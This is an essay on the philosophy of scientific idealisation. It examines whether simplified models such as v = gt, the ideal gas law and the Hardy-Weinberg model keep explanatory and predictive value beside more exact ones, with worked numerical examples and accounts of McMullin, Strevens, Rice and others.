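# Whether approximate and idealised models keep their scientific value once a more exact model exists

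## What approximations and idealisations are

A scientific model is a description, a set of equations or an imagined system that people use to reason about something in the world, which philosophers call the model's target system. Standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* include the model of a gas as a collection of billiard balls, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, in which electrons move on definite orbits, the Lotka–Volterra equations for populations of predators and prey, and the scale model of a bridge. None of these matches its target exactly, and the people who built such models often knew that from the start. Physicists calculate with frictionless planes and with masses that have no size, economists with perfectly informed buyers, and population geneticists with infinitely large populations.

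Scientists often use a false model even when a better one exists. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and physicists derive it by treating the molecules as points that exert no forces on one another. The van der Waals equation accounts for the size of molecules and the attraction between them, and it fits real gases more closely. Potochnik points out in *Abandoning Veritism* that scientists still explain the behaviour of gases with the ideal gas law, and evolutionary biologists still use simplified models of inheritance when more accurate ones are available. The lack of a better model can't explain these choices, which raises the question of what purpose the less accurate models serve.

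"Better" here means only that the errors are smaller, since in practice both models being compared are inexact. The philosopher of biology Wimsatt, in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories*, grants that a true model would beat a false one, but adds that this is "never a choice that we are given". For example, Arnold Sommerfeld improved Bohr's model of the atom by including relativity, but as Luo and Chua (2026) note in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, the improved model still treated the proton as having no internal structure.

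### A falling body

Norton (2011), in *Approximation and Idealization*, works with a case simple enough to calculate by hand. A body of unit mass falls from rest through a medium that resists it weakly, with a drag proportional to its speed. Its speed v then changes at the rate

dv/dt = g − kv,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 metres per second, every second) and k measures the friction. The solution is

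v = (g/k)(1 − exp(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

When k is small and the fall has just begun, the first term makes up nearly all of this sum, so v is approximately gt.

How wrong is the simple formula? Suppose k is 0.1 per second.

| Time since release | v = gt | Exact solution | gt is too high by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 s | 1.96 m/s | 1.94 m/s | 1% |
| 1 s | 9.80 m/s | 9.33 m/s | 5% |
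| 10 s | 98.0 m/s | 61.9 m/s | 58% |
| 60 s | 588 m/s | 97.8 m/s | about 500% |

Early in the fall the relative error is close to kt/2, so it doubles when the time doubles. Later the real speed levels off near g/k, or 98 metres per second, where drag balances gravity, while gt increases without limit. The relative error depends only on the product kt, so with a tenth of the friction each error in the table would take ten times as long to appear.

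A model's domain of validity is the range of conditions in which its error stays small enough for a stated purpose. The formula v = gt, for example, is valid for a fifth of a second if the purpose allows an error of 1%, and for about 1.9 seconds if it allows 10%. Norton declines to set a general standard, since an error of 10% may be a good result in one setting and a gross mismatch in another.

Which of two approximations is more exact also depends on the range. Keeping the second term of the series as well gives v = gt − gkt²/2, which reduces the error after one second from 5% to less than 0.2%. But after twenty seconds this formula gives a speed of zero, while the exact solution gives about 85 metres per second, and from then on the formula has the body rising. By thirty seconds it is less accurate than gt alone. Even the "exact" solution is exact only for the equation it solves, which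 assumes that drag is proportional to speed. The drag on a skydiver is more nearly proportional to the square of the speed.

### Approximation and idealisation

Norton uses this example to distinguish approximations from idealisations, which scientists and philosophers often conflate. He defines an approximation as an inexact description of the target system, and an idealisation as a different system, real or imagined, some of whose properties inexactly describe the target.

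Applied to the body falling through air, v = gt is an approximation because it describes that body slightly inaccurately. The equation is exactly true of an imagined second body with the same mass, falling under the same gravity in a vacuum. This imagined body is the idealisation, and its speed serves as an inexact description of the real body's speed. The approximation and the idealisation give the same numbers, but the idealisation introduces a second body.

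One can always turn the idealisation back into an approximation by dropping the vacuum and keeping the formula. Norton calls this demotion. Promotion is the reverse move, from a formula to a system that fits it exactly. It can fail because no such system exists, as Norton argues is the case for some limits in which the number of parts goes to infinity.

The distinction matters because an imagined system has properties beyond the one it was imagined for. In a vacuum, bodies of every shape fall alike and never reach a steady speed. Someone who uses the vacuum to reason about falling through air may assume that such properties carry over, and some of the resulting conclusions will be badly wrong. Norton's example is a clay brick standing in for a wooden block. The brick is a good guide to how the block will stack but a poor guide to whether it will float.

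Many writers, including Potochnik, use "idealisation" more loosely, for any assumption that its users know to be false. Potochnik cautions that the assumption and the model built on it can differ greatly in accuracy. For example, physicists derive the ideal gas law from the assumption that a gas consists of point particles that exert no forces, which is false of every gas, yet the law comes close to describing how many gases behave.

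### Leaving out and distorting

Some simplifications are incomplete without being false, such as a table of the planets' positions that omits their colours. Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, reserves the word "abstraction" for leaving things out while still giving a literally true description, and contrasts it with treating things as having features they clearly lack. According to Stuart and Kozlov (2024), in *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*, this way of drawing the distinction still dominates the philosophy of science.

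A single model can both abstract and distort. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of the simplest models of natural selection, which track the frequencies of a single gene's variants. These models abstract by describing a population only by those frequencies, and they distort by treating the population as infinite and free of mutations, since every real population is finite and mutations do occur.

People tend to describe distortions as omissions. The formula v = gt assigns a falling body a definite speed at every moment, and that speed is right only if k is zero, yet a physicist may say that the formula "leaves out" air resistance. Godfrey-Smith observes that such distortion is usual in mathematical work, since one generally has to imagine friction away to get an equation without it. A real omission would be a weaker statement, such as that the body moves no faster than gt, which is true with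 or without air but much less useful. A defence of simplified models that appeals only to harmless omission therefore covers fewer of them than it may seem to, and most of the equations need some other defence.

### Deliberate falsehoods and refuted beliefs

A physicist who sets friction to zero still believes that friction exists. The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger built a system around cases like this. Podnieks (2021), in *Philosophy of Modeling in the 1870s*, traces the system to a thesis that Vaihinger wrote in 1876 and published, much enlarged, as *The Philosophy of "As If"* in 1911. Vaihinger wanted to catalogue all the methods by which people "operate intentionally with consciously false ideas".

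In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, many physicists believed that heat was a substance called caloric, which flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. The theory had real successes, but caloric does not exist. Its supporters had included it because they thought it was real, not because it was convenient. Geocentric astronomy, which placed a motionless Earth at the centre of the planets' paths, also began as a belief about how the heavens are arranged.

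We have good reasons to treat deliberate falsehoods more leniently than refuted beliefs. Someone who has removed friction on purpose knows which assumption is false and in which direction the error runs, and can often estimate when it will start to matter. People who believed in caloric did not know their theory was false and could find out only through its failures. A calculation that assumes a vacuum also does not commit anyone to the existence of an extra substance, whereas the caloric theory did. Wimsatt ranks the ways a model can be false roughly by their seriousness, and puts idealisations near the mild end. He ranks models as much more seriously false if they give a wholly mistaken picture, in which many of the supposed entities do not exist. He expects little help from these, because people learn from a model's failure only if they can trace the error to a particular part of it.

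Deliberate idealisations can still fail. Luo and Chua count Einstein's static universe among the idealisations that failed, along with the mechanical structure that physicists gave to the ether, the supposed medium of light waves. A refuted belief can also become a deliberate simplification. Physicists long took Newton's mechanics to be correct, and engineers now use the same equations knowing that they are inaccurate at speeds near that of light.

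Norton describes how a scientific realist, someone who thinks successful theories are at least roughly right about what exists, may try to say the same of caloric. On this reading, "caloric" always referred to what we call heat, in situations where no heat turns into work and no work into heat. The antirealist answers that the old theory was an inexact description and that its central term referred to nothing. The realist's reading is a reinterpretation, because the theory's proponents thought they were describing a real substance, as the philosopher of physics Bryan Roberts stresses in his lecture *Idealisation*.

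### What an inexact model might be good for

Predictive value is the easiest kind to check. For the first second of the fall, v = gt predicts the speed to within about 5%, which is accurate enough for many purposes.

Explanation is harder to define. A book and a heavy pencil dropped together land at nearly the same moment. The vacuum model offers a reason, since the mass of the body does not appear in v = gt, and a full calculation of the air flow around each object might only obscure that reason. Whether a false model can explain anything is one of the main points in dispute. Understanding is close to explanation, but it is something a person has. Potochnik treats it as both a cognitive state and an achievement, so a more accurate account may produce less understanding if the detail keeps people from seeing the pattern.

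Scientists also use approximations and idealisations to make calculation easier. Some problems have no exact general solution that anyone can write down. Ladyman's example is the motion of three bodies under their mutual gravity. In other cases, a fundamental theory exists but is too hard to calculate with. Quantum chromodynamics is the relevant theory for the particles inside an atomic nucleus, for example, but physicists still use simpler models of the nucleus.

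Wimsatt values false models most for guiding people towards better ones. He lists twelve ways in which they can do this, and several depend on the residual, which is what remains of an observation after one subtracts the model's prediction. For example, after one second the falling body moves 0.47 metres per second more slowly than the wrong formula, gt, predicts. If one guesses that the missing term is gkt²/2, this shortfall gives a friction coefficient k of about 0.097, close to the true 0.1.

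Wimsatt's own example comes from early genetics. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant set out to map the genes on a chromosome of the fruit fly. Pairs of chromosomes exchange segments, and he assumed that an exchange separates two genes more often the further apart they lie. If genes A, B and C sit in a row, the separation rate for A and C should then equal the rate for A and B plus the rate for B and C. This held for genes close together, but for distant ones the rate was slightly too low, and the shortfall grew with distance. Sturtevant explained that a second exchange between two genes brings them back together, so the count misses both exchanges. He then found fewer of these double exchanges than chance would produce, and inferred that one exchange hinders another nearby. Departures from an overly simple rule led him to both discoveries.

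A model can have some of these merits and lack others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, very simple "toy" models usually predict badly and seem to serve other purposes. A model that is obsolete for prediction may therefore still be useful in other ways.

### The main views

Ernan McMullin, whose 1985 paper shaped much of the debate, held that scientists justify a simplified model by gradually adding back the complications they removed. Luo and Chua defend a less demanding version, in which comparison with a somewhat more realistic model can justify a simplification even if nobody ever reaches a complete description. Michael Strevens holds that a good explanatory model is accurate about the causes that make a difference to the outcome and contains false assumptions only about factors that don't. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice reply that some distortions cannot be removed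 without dismantling the whole model.

Catherine Elgin goes further in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), arguing that scientists not only may but should neglect certain features, because too much information hides the patterns that matter. Potochnik agrees that false assumptions contribute to understanding by being false. Sullivan and Khalifa, in *Idealizations and Understanding*, think that this overstates what falsehood contributes, and that the false parts of a model provide only convenience. Khalifa takes a more favourable view of falsehood in *Non-Factive Understanding*, written with Doyle, Egan and others. They argue that replacing the false claim in the derivation of the ideal gas law with a more accurate one would not improve anyone's understanding.

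## The view that simplified models should be corrected or dropped as science improves

If explaining something means giving the true reasons for it, a model that its users know to be false can't explain anything. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) gave this idea its standard form. On its account, an explanation is an argument whose premises state general laws and particular conditions, and whose conclusion describes what happened. Its first example is the mercury in a thermometer, which drops briefly before it rises when the thermometer is plunged into hot water. The glass warms first and expands, which makes more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass does. One can deduce both the drop and the rise from the laws of thermal expansion and a few facts about the thermometer.

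Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions on such an argument. The conclusion must follow from the premises, and the premises must include a law that the argument needs, be testable by observation or experiment, and be true. They considered requiring strong support from the evidence available at the time instead of truth, but rejected this because an account could then stop being a correct explanation when unfavourable evidence came in. They thought it more sensible to conclude that such an account had never been a correct explanation and had only seemed likely to be one.

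A physicist who derives a body's speed by assuming there is no air resistance is in an even worse position, because she knows from the start that the assumption is false. Once a model that includes air resistance exists, the only reason left to use the simpler one would be convenience.

Requiring explanations to be true excludes too much. Wayne notes in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization* that rival accounts of explanation also require truth, including those on which to explain is to identify causes, and that virtually nothing physicists call an explanation meets the standard. One of Hempel and Oppenheim's own examples fails it. They say that Galileo's law of free fall near the Earth's surface can be explained by deducing it from Newton's laws. But in Newton's theory gravity weakens with height, by about three parts in 100,000 over 100 metres, so his laws imply only that Galileo's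 law is very nearly right. Physicists in 1948 also knew that Newton's laws were inexact. Hempel and Oppenheim apply the same four conditions to prediction, where requiring truth is even harder to defend, since v = gt predicts the speed of short falls well despite its false premise.

Niiniluoto (2018), in *Explanation by Idealized Theories*, would require only that an explanatory theory be "truthlike", or close to the truth. Newton's theory qualifies again under this standard, and the dispute becomes how close to the truth a model has to be and how anyone could find out.

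In *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, Mäki (2019) reports two other critics who objected to idealisation outright. The sociologist Peter Blau, writing about bureaucracy in 1956, held that generalisations about idealised states "have no place in science" because systematic research can't test them. If a claim is true only of a perfect bureaucracy, its defenders can blame any contrary observation on the imperfections of real ones. The philosopher Onora O'Neill complained in 1987 that idealisation adds too much that is false of human agents.

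Mäki replies that an idealisation is not an assertion about the world. An economist who sets a country's exports and imports to zero doesn't believe that the country has no foreign trade. She may mean that its trade is too small to matter for her purpose, that the model is for countries with little trade, that the mathematics is easier this way, or that a later version will put trade back. This partly answers Blau, because one can test whether trade is small enough to ignore by building a version that includes it. But easier mathematics is no reason to believe the results, and a plan to put trade back only helps if someone carries it out.

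### Putting the complications back

McMullin's (1985) defence of simplified models depends on later correcting their simplifications. He took his main cases from Galileo, whose ideal pendulum swings without air resistance on a weightless string that doesn't stretch. Its period is proportional to the square root of its length. Real pendulums slow down and stop, but a physicist can add air resistance to the equation and see whether the predictions improve. For McMullin, a simplification is a temporary aid, and such improvements justify it. Jebeile and Kennedy (2015), in *Explaining with Models*, state the resulting test that a model explains only if correcting its simplifications would make it a more accurate representation of its target.

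The corrections have to come from theory. Anyone can make a formula fit by adding enough adjustable constants, so a better fit achieved that way is no evidence that the original model was on the right track. McMullin thought that when independently justified corrections do improve a model, the improvement needs explaining. *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (Bakshi, 2022) quotes his explanation, which is that the original model already "idealizes the real structure of the object". He made the same argument for models that leave something open, such as Ernest Rutherford's early model of the atom, when later research fills the gap. He considered this perhaps the strongest argument for scientific realism.

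Successful corrections don't always show that the original model captured a structure its successors share, because an improved model may not keep much of the original. Jebeile and Kennedy cite an objection by the philosopher Margaret Morrison, who found that a corrected model sometimes contradicts the model it came from. In such a case, no single structure survives all the corrections.

Wayne argues that even Galileo's pendulum fails McMullin's test. Physicists can solve the corrected equation exactly if air resistance is proportional to speed, as Galileo supposed, but not if part of it grows with the square of the speed, as it does for real pendulums. The usual method of adding small correction terms also fails over many swings, because some of the terms grow without limit. Physicists avoid this problem by assuming that the pendulum keeps swinging regularly, with a size and frequency that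 change only slowly. They know this from watching pendulums, not from the equation, so Wayne concludes that theory alone doesn't justify the correction. This seems right, but the objection is limited, because a computer can solve the same equation in small steps without assuming regular swings, and physicists can check the approximate solution against the result.

McMullin's approach fits a rule about which of a model's consequences to believe. The philosopher of physics John Earman stated the rule in 2004, writing that an effect is not genuine "if it disappears when the idealizations are removed" (quoted by Luo and Chua). By this rule, the near-simultaneous landing of the book and the pencil is genuine, because it still happens after a short drop through air. The unlimited speed of a body falling in a vacuum is an artefact, because even very thin air eventually makes the speed level off.

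### Carbon dioxide in two equations

The ideal gas law is PV = nRT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas in moles, T the absolute temperature and R a constant. The van der Waals equation is

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT.

The constant b allows for the space that the molecules take up, and a for the attraction between them, which reduces the pressure on the walls. Setting both to zero gives the ideal gas law again. For carbon dioxide a is about 3.64 L² bar/mol² and b about 0.0427 L/mol, so for one mole at 300 K (27 °C) the two equations give these pressures:

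| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals | Ideal gas law is higher by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24.6 L | 1.014 bar | 1.010 bar | 0.4% |
| 10 L | 2.49 bar | 2.47 bar | 1% |
| 1 L | 24.9 bar | 22.4 bar | 11% |
| 0.5 L | 49.9 bar | 40.0 bar | 25% |

When the molar volume V is large, the relative difference is close to (a/RT − b)/V, or about 0.10 divided by V in litres per mole. Someone who can tolerate a 1% difference may therefore use the ideal gas law for carbon dioxide at this temperature at molar volumes above about 10.4 litres, which means pressures below about 2.4 bar. Nobody could work out this limit from PV = nRT alone. Here the better equation gives scientists a reason to keep using the simpler one within a known range.

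It also gives them a reason to stop using it elsewhere. At 300 K carbon dioxide turns to liquid when the pressure reaches about 67 bar, whereas a gas that obeyed the ideal gas law would never condense. Luo and Chua note that the van der Waals equation does predict a transition between vapour and liquid, at least qualitatively. The ideal gas's inability to condense is therefore, by Earman's principle, an artefact of leaving out the size of the molecules and the attraction between them.

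In the example, not every correction improves the result. Correcting the ideal gas law at 1 litre only for the size of the molecules raises the pressure to 26.1 bar. This is 16% above the van der Waals value and less accurate than the uncorrected result. Correcting only for attraction gives 21.3 bar, which is 5% too low. The two false assumptions cause errors in opposite directions, so removing one can leave the other's error with nothing to offset it.

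For the same reason, a good match does not show that each assumption is harmless. At about 1,030 K and 1 litre, the ideal gas law agrees with the van der Waals equation to within 0.2%. Yet each of the van der Waals equation's two corrections would change the pressure by more than 4% on its own, and together they nearly cancel. So McMullin's test is more reliable for a set of corrections than for each one separately.

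All these percentages measure the difference from a better model, not from the gas itself. The van der Waals equation still treats molecules as featureless hard spheres.

Jebeile and Kennedy describe another use for a simpler model after it has been corrected. In a 2015 study, Puchwein and colleagues simulated the thin gas between galaxies while radiation was stripping electrons from its atoms. One set of simulations assumed that the gas adjusts instantly to changes in the radiation, and a more realistic set included a delay. The gas heated up much more in the realistic set. Running both let the researchers attribute the extra heating to the delay, which would have been hard with the realistic simulations alone. They still recommended including the delay in future work, so the simpler version was valuable here as a baseline rather than as a description of the gas.

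### Whether there is anything to reverse

Talk of putting complications back into a model implies that someone took them out. *Deidealization* (Knuuttila and Morgan 2019) replies that scientists often start with something simple and abstract, and never had a full description to simplify. The history of the gas laws supports this. In the 1660s, Robert Boyle found by experimenting with trapped air that its pressure is inversely proportional to its volume. Johannes van der Waals did not publish his equation, with its correction terms a and b, until 1873, so the ideal gas law did not come from removing those terms.

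If a model wasn't made by removing complications, there is no list of complications to restore. Knuuttila and Morgan take most of their examples from economics, including the "economic man" that Frank Knight described in 1921, who has perfect knowledge and foresight. The obvious correction is to make him partly ignorant, but there is more than one kind of ignorance to add, because Knight distinguished risk, where one can assign probabilities, from genuine uncertainty, where one can't. Knight later remarked that his perfectly informed man was really a slot machine, with no intelligence at all. A realistic version would need the ability to reason, and nothing in Knight's model shows how to add it.

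Corrections can also require new concepts. When economists extended the model of supply and demand from goods to labour, they had to treat people without jobs as having chosen leisure, which led to the idea of "voluntary unemployment". This is a substantial and disputable claim that nobody could have reached by restoring a missing detail. Making a model more realistic can also mean rewriting its mathematics or giving an abstract term a measurable meaning, as health economists did when they turned "utility" into quality-adjusted life years. Knuuttila and Morgan conclude that this work is creative and that there is no precise scale for ranking models by how idealised they are.

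They also doubt that scientists can usually correct a model's assumptions separately. Factors that are each small enough to ignore may matter together, and a newly added cause may interact with those already in the model. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, likewise denies that one can generally divide a model's results into contributions from its accurate and inaccurate parts. The carbon dioxide figures illustrate the problem on a small scale, though in that case the two corrections are explicit and anyone can calculate their joint effect.

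### Comparison with a less idealised model

Luo and Chua accept that scientists neither start from a full description nor reach one. They require only that the simplified model be close in the respects that matter to something we have independent reason to think is more realistic. It doesn't matter which was discovered first. The ideal gas law came before the van der Waals equation, but once van der Waals published his equation, scientists could compare the two.

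How good an approximation must be depends on its purpose. Luo and Chua give the example of a stick figure, which is adequate for studying how arms and legs swing in walking but useless for studying facial expressions. They also don't require scientists to switch to a more realistic model once one exists, since the simpler one may be easier to use or even explain more. Their position is very different from the view that scientists should drop simplified models as better ones become available. But Knuuttila and Morgan still have a good point about cases like Knight's economic man, because a comparison requires a more realistic model and economists may not have one.

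Comparisons are most rigorous between models that share the same equations and differ only in the values of certain constants. The van der Waals equation defines a family of such models, which includes the ideal gas when the constants a and b are zero. As a and b shrink, the pressure approaches the ideal gas value, and one can calculate the error at every stage. The constants are fixed for a particular gas, but their effects shrink in the same way as the volume grows.

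Luo and Chua use black holes to show what physicists can do when they have no suitable constant to vary. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published an exact solution of Einstein's equations of general relativity for the space around a perfectly spherical mass. The solution describes a black hole with a singularity at its centre, where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. Physicists long suspected that the singularity was an artefact of the symmetry. If matter falls inwards perfectly evenly, it all arrives at one point, but in a lopsided collapse it might miss. The direct way to check would be to solve the equations again for a slightly lopsided collapse, but that is rarely possible without symmetry.

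In 1965 Roger Penrose found a way round this, which he and Stephen Hawking later extended. He reasoned about the paths that light can take instead of solving the equations. He assumed that energy density is never negative, that no path through spacetime loops back into its own past, and that the collapse produces a "closed trapped surface", from which even light aimed outwards converges. He then proved, without assuming any symmetry, that some path must stop after a finite length and cannot be continued.

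Penrose's models belong to a different family from Schwarzschild's, and they define a singularity differently, as a path that ends and not as infinite curvature. Luo and Chua concede that the two don't go together in every situation. They argue that the concepts are continuous, because both mark a boundary beyond which general relativity can't describe what happens. Penrose had also assumed that trapped surfaces exist, which nobody had shown. Demetrios Christodoulou closed much of that gap in 2009 by proving that they can form from generic starting conditions. (Luo and Chua also accept comparison with measurements, which is how Bohr's atom first won support.)

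Comparisons between families support a narrower conclusion than the comparison between the gas equations does. Within general relativity, the breakdown at a singularity passes Earman's test because it remains when the symmetry is removed. Infinite curvature is less secure, because Penrose did not prove that it remains. The comparison also gives no error estimate, so an astronomer can't use Penrose's theorem to find out how far Schwarzschild's solution misplaces an orbit around a real, lopsided object.

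## The view that a good simplification distorts only what makes no difference

A false assumption may need no correction if it does not affect what one wants to explain. Michael Strevens built a theory of explanation around this idea in a 2008 book. In *Depth*, a summary of the book, Strevens (2011) accepts the common view that to explain something is to describe its causes. But he thinks a good explanation cites only the causes that determine whether the thing happens, which he calls difference-makers, and leaves out those that affect only how it happens.

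One finds the difference-makers by starting with a true description of the causes and making it less specific, as long as the description still implies the event or makes it very likely. Weatherson's *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem* illustrates this with Sam, who is vomiting after eating a carton of raw eggs. Saying that Sam bought the eggs at midday adds nothing, since eggs bought at any other time would have had the same effect.

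An even less specific explanation is that Sam either ate the eggs or drank a bottle of vodka. Vomiting still follows, but the explanation is worse. Strevens rules it out because he requires the causal histories an explanation allows to form a continuous range, and there are no intermediate cases between eating the eggs and drinking the vodka. Throwing a brick at a window at 5 miles per hour and throwing one at 30 do belong to such a range, because a brick can be thrown at every speed in between.

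### Boyle's law without collisions

Strevens's main example is Boyle's law, by which the pressure of a gas at constant temperature is inversely proportional to its volume. The usual derivation follows one molecule of mass m as it bounces between opposite walls of a cubic box with sides of length L. If v is its speed towards the wall, it hits that wall once every 2L/v seconds and delivers a momentum of 2mv each time. The average force is therefore mv²/L. Dividing by the area of the wall, L², gives a pressure of mv²/V, where V is the volume of the box. For N molecules,

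PV = Nm⟨v²⟩,

where ⟨v²⟩ is the average of v² over all the molecules. This average stays the same if the temperature does, so PV is constant.

The derivation assumes that every molecule crosses the box without colliding with another. In ordinary air, a molecule collides with others several billion times a second. The model excludes these collisions by treating the molecules as infinitely small. Strevens holds that this does no harm because collisions make no difference to whether a gas obeys Boyle's law.

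Mike W., a physics teacher at the University of Illinois, explains in *Collisions and the Ideal gas Law* (2014) why a model that ignores collisions between molecules still gives the right pressure. In a short enough period, hardly any molecules collide, and only those already close to the wall can reach it. Their positions and velocities are distributed just as they would be in the collision-free model, so they push on the wall equally hard. The argument works even if no molecule crosses the whole box.

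Mike W. adds, however, that collisions justify the assumed distributions, since after many collisions almost any starting arrangement of molecules evens out. Doyle and colleagues call the assumption that molecules do not interact internally inconsistent, because without some interaction a gas would not settle into the equilibrium that gives it a definite pressure and temperature.

This challenges the claim that collisions make no difference, but probably doesn't refute it. In a very thin gas, most molecules cross the container without meeting another, and Boyle's law holds at least as well there. Contact with the walls evens out the molecules' motion instead. It makes a difference that something evens out the motion, but collisions between molecules are only one way for that to happen. The collision-free model assumes that the motion is evened out and doesn't explain how.

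Whether a factor makes a difference also depends on what one is explaining. Brian Weatherson (2004), in *Idealisations in Economics*, credits Strevens with this point and gives the example of a gas escaping from an open container. Air molecules at room temperature move at several hundred metres per second, so without collisions they would cover a metre in a few thousandths of a second, but collisions slow their spread so much that they typically take hours to get that far through still air. A model without collisions therefore explains the pressure of a gas but not how fast it spreads.

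Weatherson uses this view against the economist Milton Friedman. When models that assume people are perfectly rational succeeded in some markets, Friedman took this as indirect support for using them elsewhere, for example to predict racial discrimination by employers. But irrationality may make no difference to one outcome and a large difference to another.

### Why more detail can make an explanation worse

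An explanation of Boyle's law could leave out collisions. Strevens thinks scientists instead deny that they happen, partly to keep the mathematics simple and partly to communicate that collisions don't matter, a surprising fact given how many there are. He gives a similar example in *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*. Physicists treat light as rays with no width when they explain the bright curves that sunlight makes after passing through a glass of water, and so communicate that light's wave properties are irrelevant to the curves' basic shape.

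However, a modeller may also set a factor to zero because she can't solve the equations otherwise, so the zero alone doesn't show that the factor is irrelevant. Readers need some other reason to believe that it is, such as the argument about molecules near the wall.

Weatherson explains how a literally false assumption can contribute to a true explanation. His example is four competing petrol stations on one corner that nearly always charge the same price. The economist explains this by saying that any station charging more would lose all its customers, because drivers can compare prices at no cost, prefer to keep their money and regard the petrol as identical. None of this is exactly true. On Strevens's account, however, "no cost" means a cost within a small range that includes zero, much as someone who calls Brazil triangular means it is roughly triangular. The size of the range depends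 on the question. An economist can ignore the cost of finding out prices when explaining why the prices match, but not when explaining why the stations put up such large signs.

If that is what the assumption means, replacing it with the exact cost of checking each price would make the explanation worse, for the same reason that it doesn't help to know when Sam bought the eggs. A more exact model of a gas can also be a worse explanation. Physicists can derive the ideal gas law from a sum over all the gas's possible states. Doyle and colleagues note that if N particles don't interact, the volume enters this sum as V multiplied by itself N times. With interactions, a complicated sum over the positions of all the particles replaces that factor. This gives a more accurate pressure but makes it harder to see why pressure depends on volume as it does.

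The philosopher David Lewis took the opposite view. According to Weatherson, he held in 1986 that the most detailed causal account is the best explanation and that people prefer shorter ones for practical reasons. It is hard to say who is right about Sam's eggs. Strevens has a better argument in Boyle's law, which helium, nitrogen and carbon dioxide all obey approximately even though the forces between their molecules differ. An explanation that depended on the exact forces in carbon dioxide would not show why the other gases behave the same way. Those forces do matter for explaining why carbon dioxide departs from the law at high pressure, and the van der Waals equation is the better model for that purpose.

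Strevens's requirement of a continuous range causes trouble in economics. Weatherson discusses a 1988 study by Hendricks and Porter of auctions for the right to drill for oil in the Gulf of Mexico. Firms that already had rights to a neighbouring tract made large profits on average, and other firms made roughly none. A simple game gives the same result when one bidder knows exactly what the tract is worth, the other knows nothing, and each plays the best strategy against the other. These extremes of knowledge and ignorance are false but probably harmless. It is harder to explain why real firms would play such strategies. They may be good at calculating, they may fear that their plans will leak, or firms that bid differently may have gone out of business. An explanation that covers all these possibilities looks like "eggs or vodka", yet economists find it satisfactory.

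### Core causes and isolated causes

Michael Weisberg described a similar practice in 2007, which he called "minimalist idealisation". Rohwer and Rice report in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (2013) that he defined it as building models that include "only the core causal factors which gave rise to the phenomenon". He contrasted it with "Galilean idealisation", the temporary kind that McMullin defended. Better computers or mathematics give scientists no reason to undo a minimalist idealisation, because adding the missing factors would not improve the explanation.

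Weisberg counts Strevens's account as an example of minimalist idealisation, and both use Boyle's law to illustrate it, but they differ in how strict they are. Under Strevens's test, each factor either makes a difference or doesn't. Rice notes that Weisberg might require only the most important causes, and that in his 2013 book Weisberg seems to tolerate some distortion even of causes that make a difference.

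Mäki compares idealisations to the controls in a laboratory experiment, which keep out other influences so that the experimenter can study one on its own. His main example is a model of farming that the German economist Johann Heinrich von Thünen published in 1826. The model has a single town on a flat, uniformly fertile plain with no rivers, and farmers who know everything relevant and maximise their profits. Suppose a hectare of vegetables earns 100 next to the town, less 10 for every kilometre of transport, while a hectare of grain earns 60, less 2 per kilometre. Vegetables then earn more up to 5 kilometres from the town, and grain earns more from there until it stops being profitable at 30 kilometres, so the crops form rings around the town.

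Mäki agrees with Strevens that such a model can be right about a real cause and that its false assumptions help to show that cause at work. But rivers and hills affect where people grow crops. Thünen left them out because they hide the effect of distance, which he said "we see but dimly in reality", not because they are irrelevant. Strevens could call them irrelevant only to a rougher fact, such as the tendency of perishable crops to grow near towns. Mäki also describes using the model to help explain departures from the rings. The model then serves as a baseline, and the rivers and hills that Thünen left out explain the departures.

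*Isolation Is Not Characteristic of Models* objects that models typically also idealise the factor under study. Thünen's model seems to bear this out, since the factor it studies works through farmers' decisions, which the model assumes are perfectly informed and perfectly rational. A laboratory control removes outside influences but leaves what is being studied unchanged, so Mäki's comparison fits only some of Thünen's assumptions.

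### Whether a model splits into true and false parts

All these accounts depend on dividing a model's results between its accurate and inaccurate parts, so Rice's doubts about that division apply to them. He also rejects their assumption that the inaccurate parts distort only things that don't matter. He lists six false assumptions behind the ideal gas law, including that molecules take up no space and that their velocities are statistically independent, and asks what the law would look like without them. He thinks the question has no answer, because physicists couldn't use the mathematics without these assumptions.

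Boyle's law requires fewer assumptions than this suggests. The derivation above uses only the average of v², so any spread of speeds with the same average v² gives the same pressure. The argument about molecules near the wall does not assume that molecules never collide.

Another of Rice's cases is the Hardy–Weinberg model, a basic result in population genetics. Suppose a gene has two variants, A1 and A2, which make up shares p and q of the copies in a population. If individuals mate at random, a child receives A1 from both parents with probability p², one of each variant with probability 2pq, and A2 from both with probability q². With p = 0.6, these come to 36%, 48% and 16%. The share of A1 among the children is then 36% plus half of 48%, or 60% again, so the generation after them has the same proportions. Even a population that began with 60% carrying two copies of A1 and 40% two copies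 of A2 would reach these proportions in one generation. The model explains why inheritance alone doesn't use up genetic variation.

The Hardy-Weinberg model assumes an infinite population that mates completely at random, with no mutation, migration or natural selection. Rice makes two objections to the view that these assumptions distort only what makes no difference. First, they distort things that do make a difference. In every finite population, for example, gene frequencies change by chance, which biologists call drift. Second, the model's mathematics depends on them. Without an infinite population and random mating, the genotype proportions no longer stay fixed, and Rice concludes that the framework no longer applies.

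The best reply is to replace the false assumptions instead of just deleting them. In a population of N individuals, the standard model of drift gives a typical chance change in p of √(pq/2N) per generation. For p = 0.6, this is about 11 percentage points in a population of 10, 1.1 points in a population of 1,000 and 0.11 points in one of 100,000. The assumption of random mating can be relaxed in a similar way. With inbreeding of degree F, the share of individuals with one copy of each variant falls from 2pq to 2pq(1 − F), so an F of 0.01 reduces it from 48% to about 47.5%. The proportions are no longer exactly fixed, but how far they move can be calculated with the same mathematics. Luo and Chua ask for this kind of comparison with a more realistic model.

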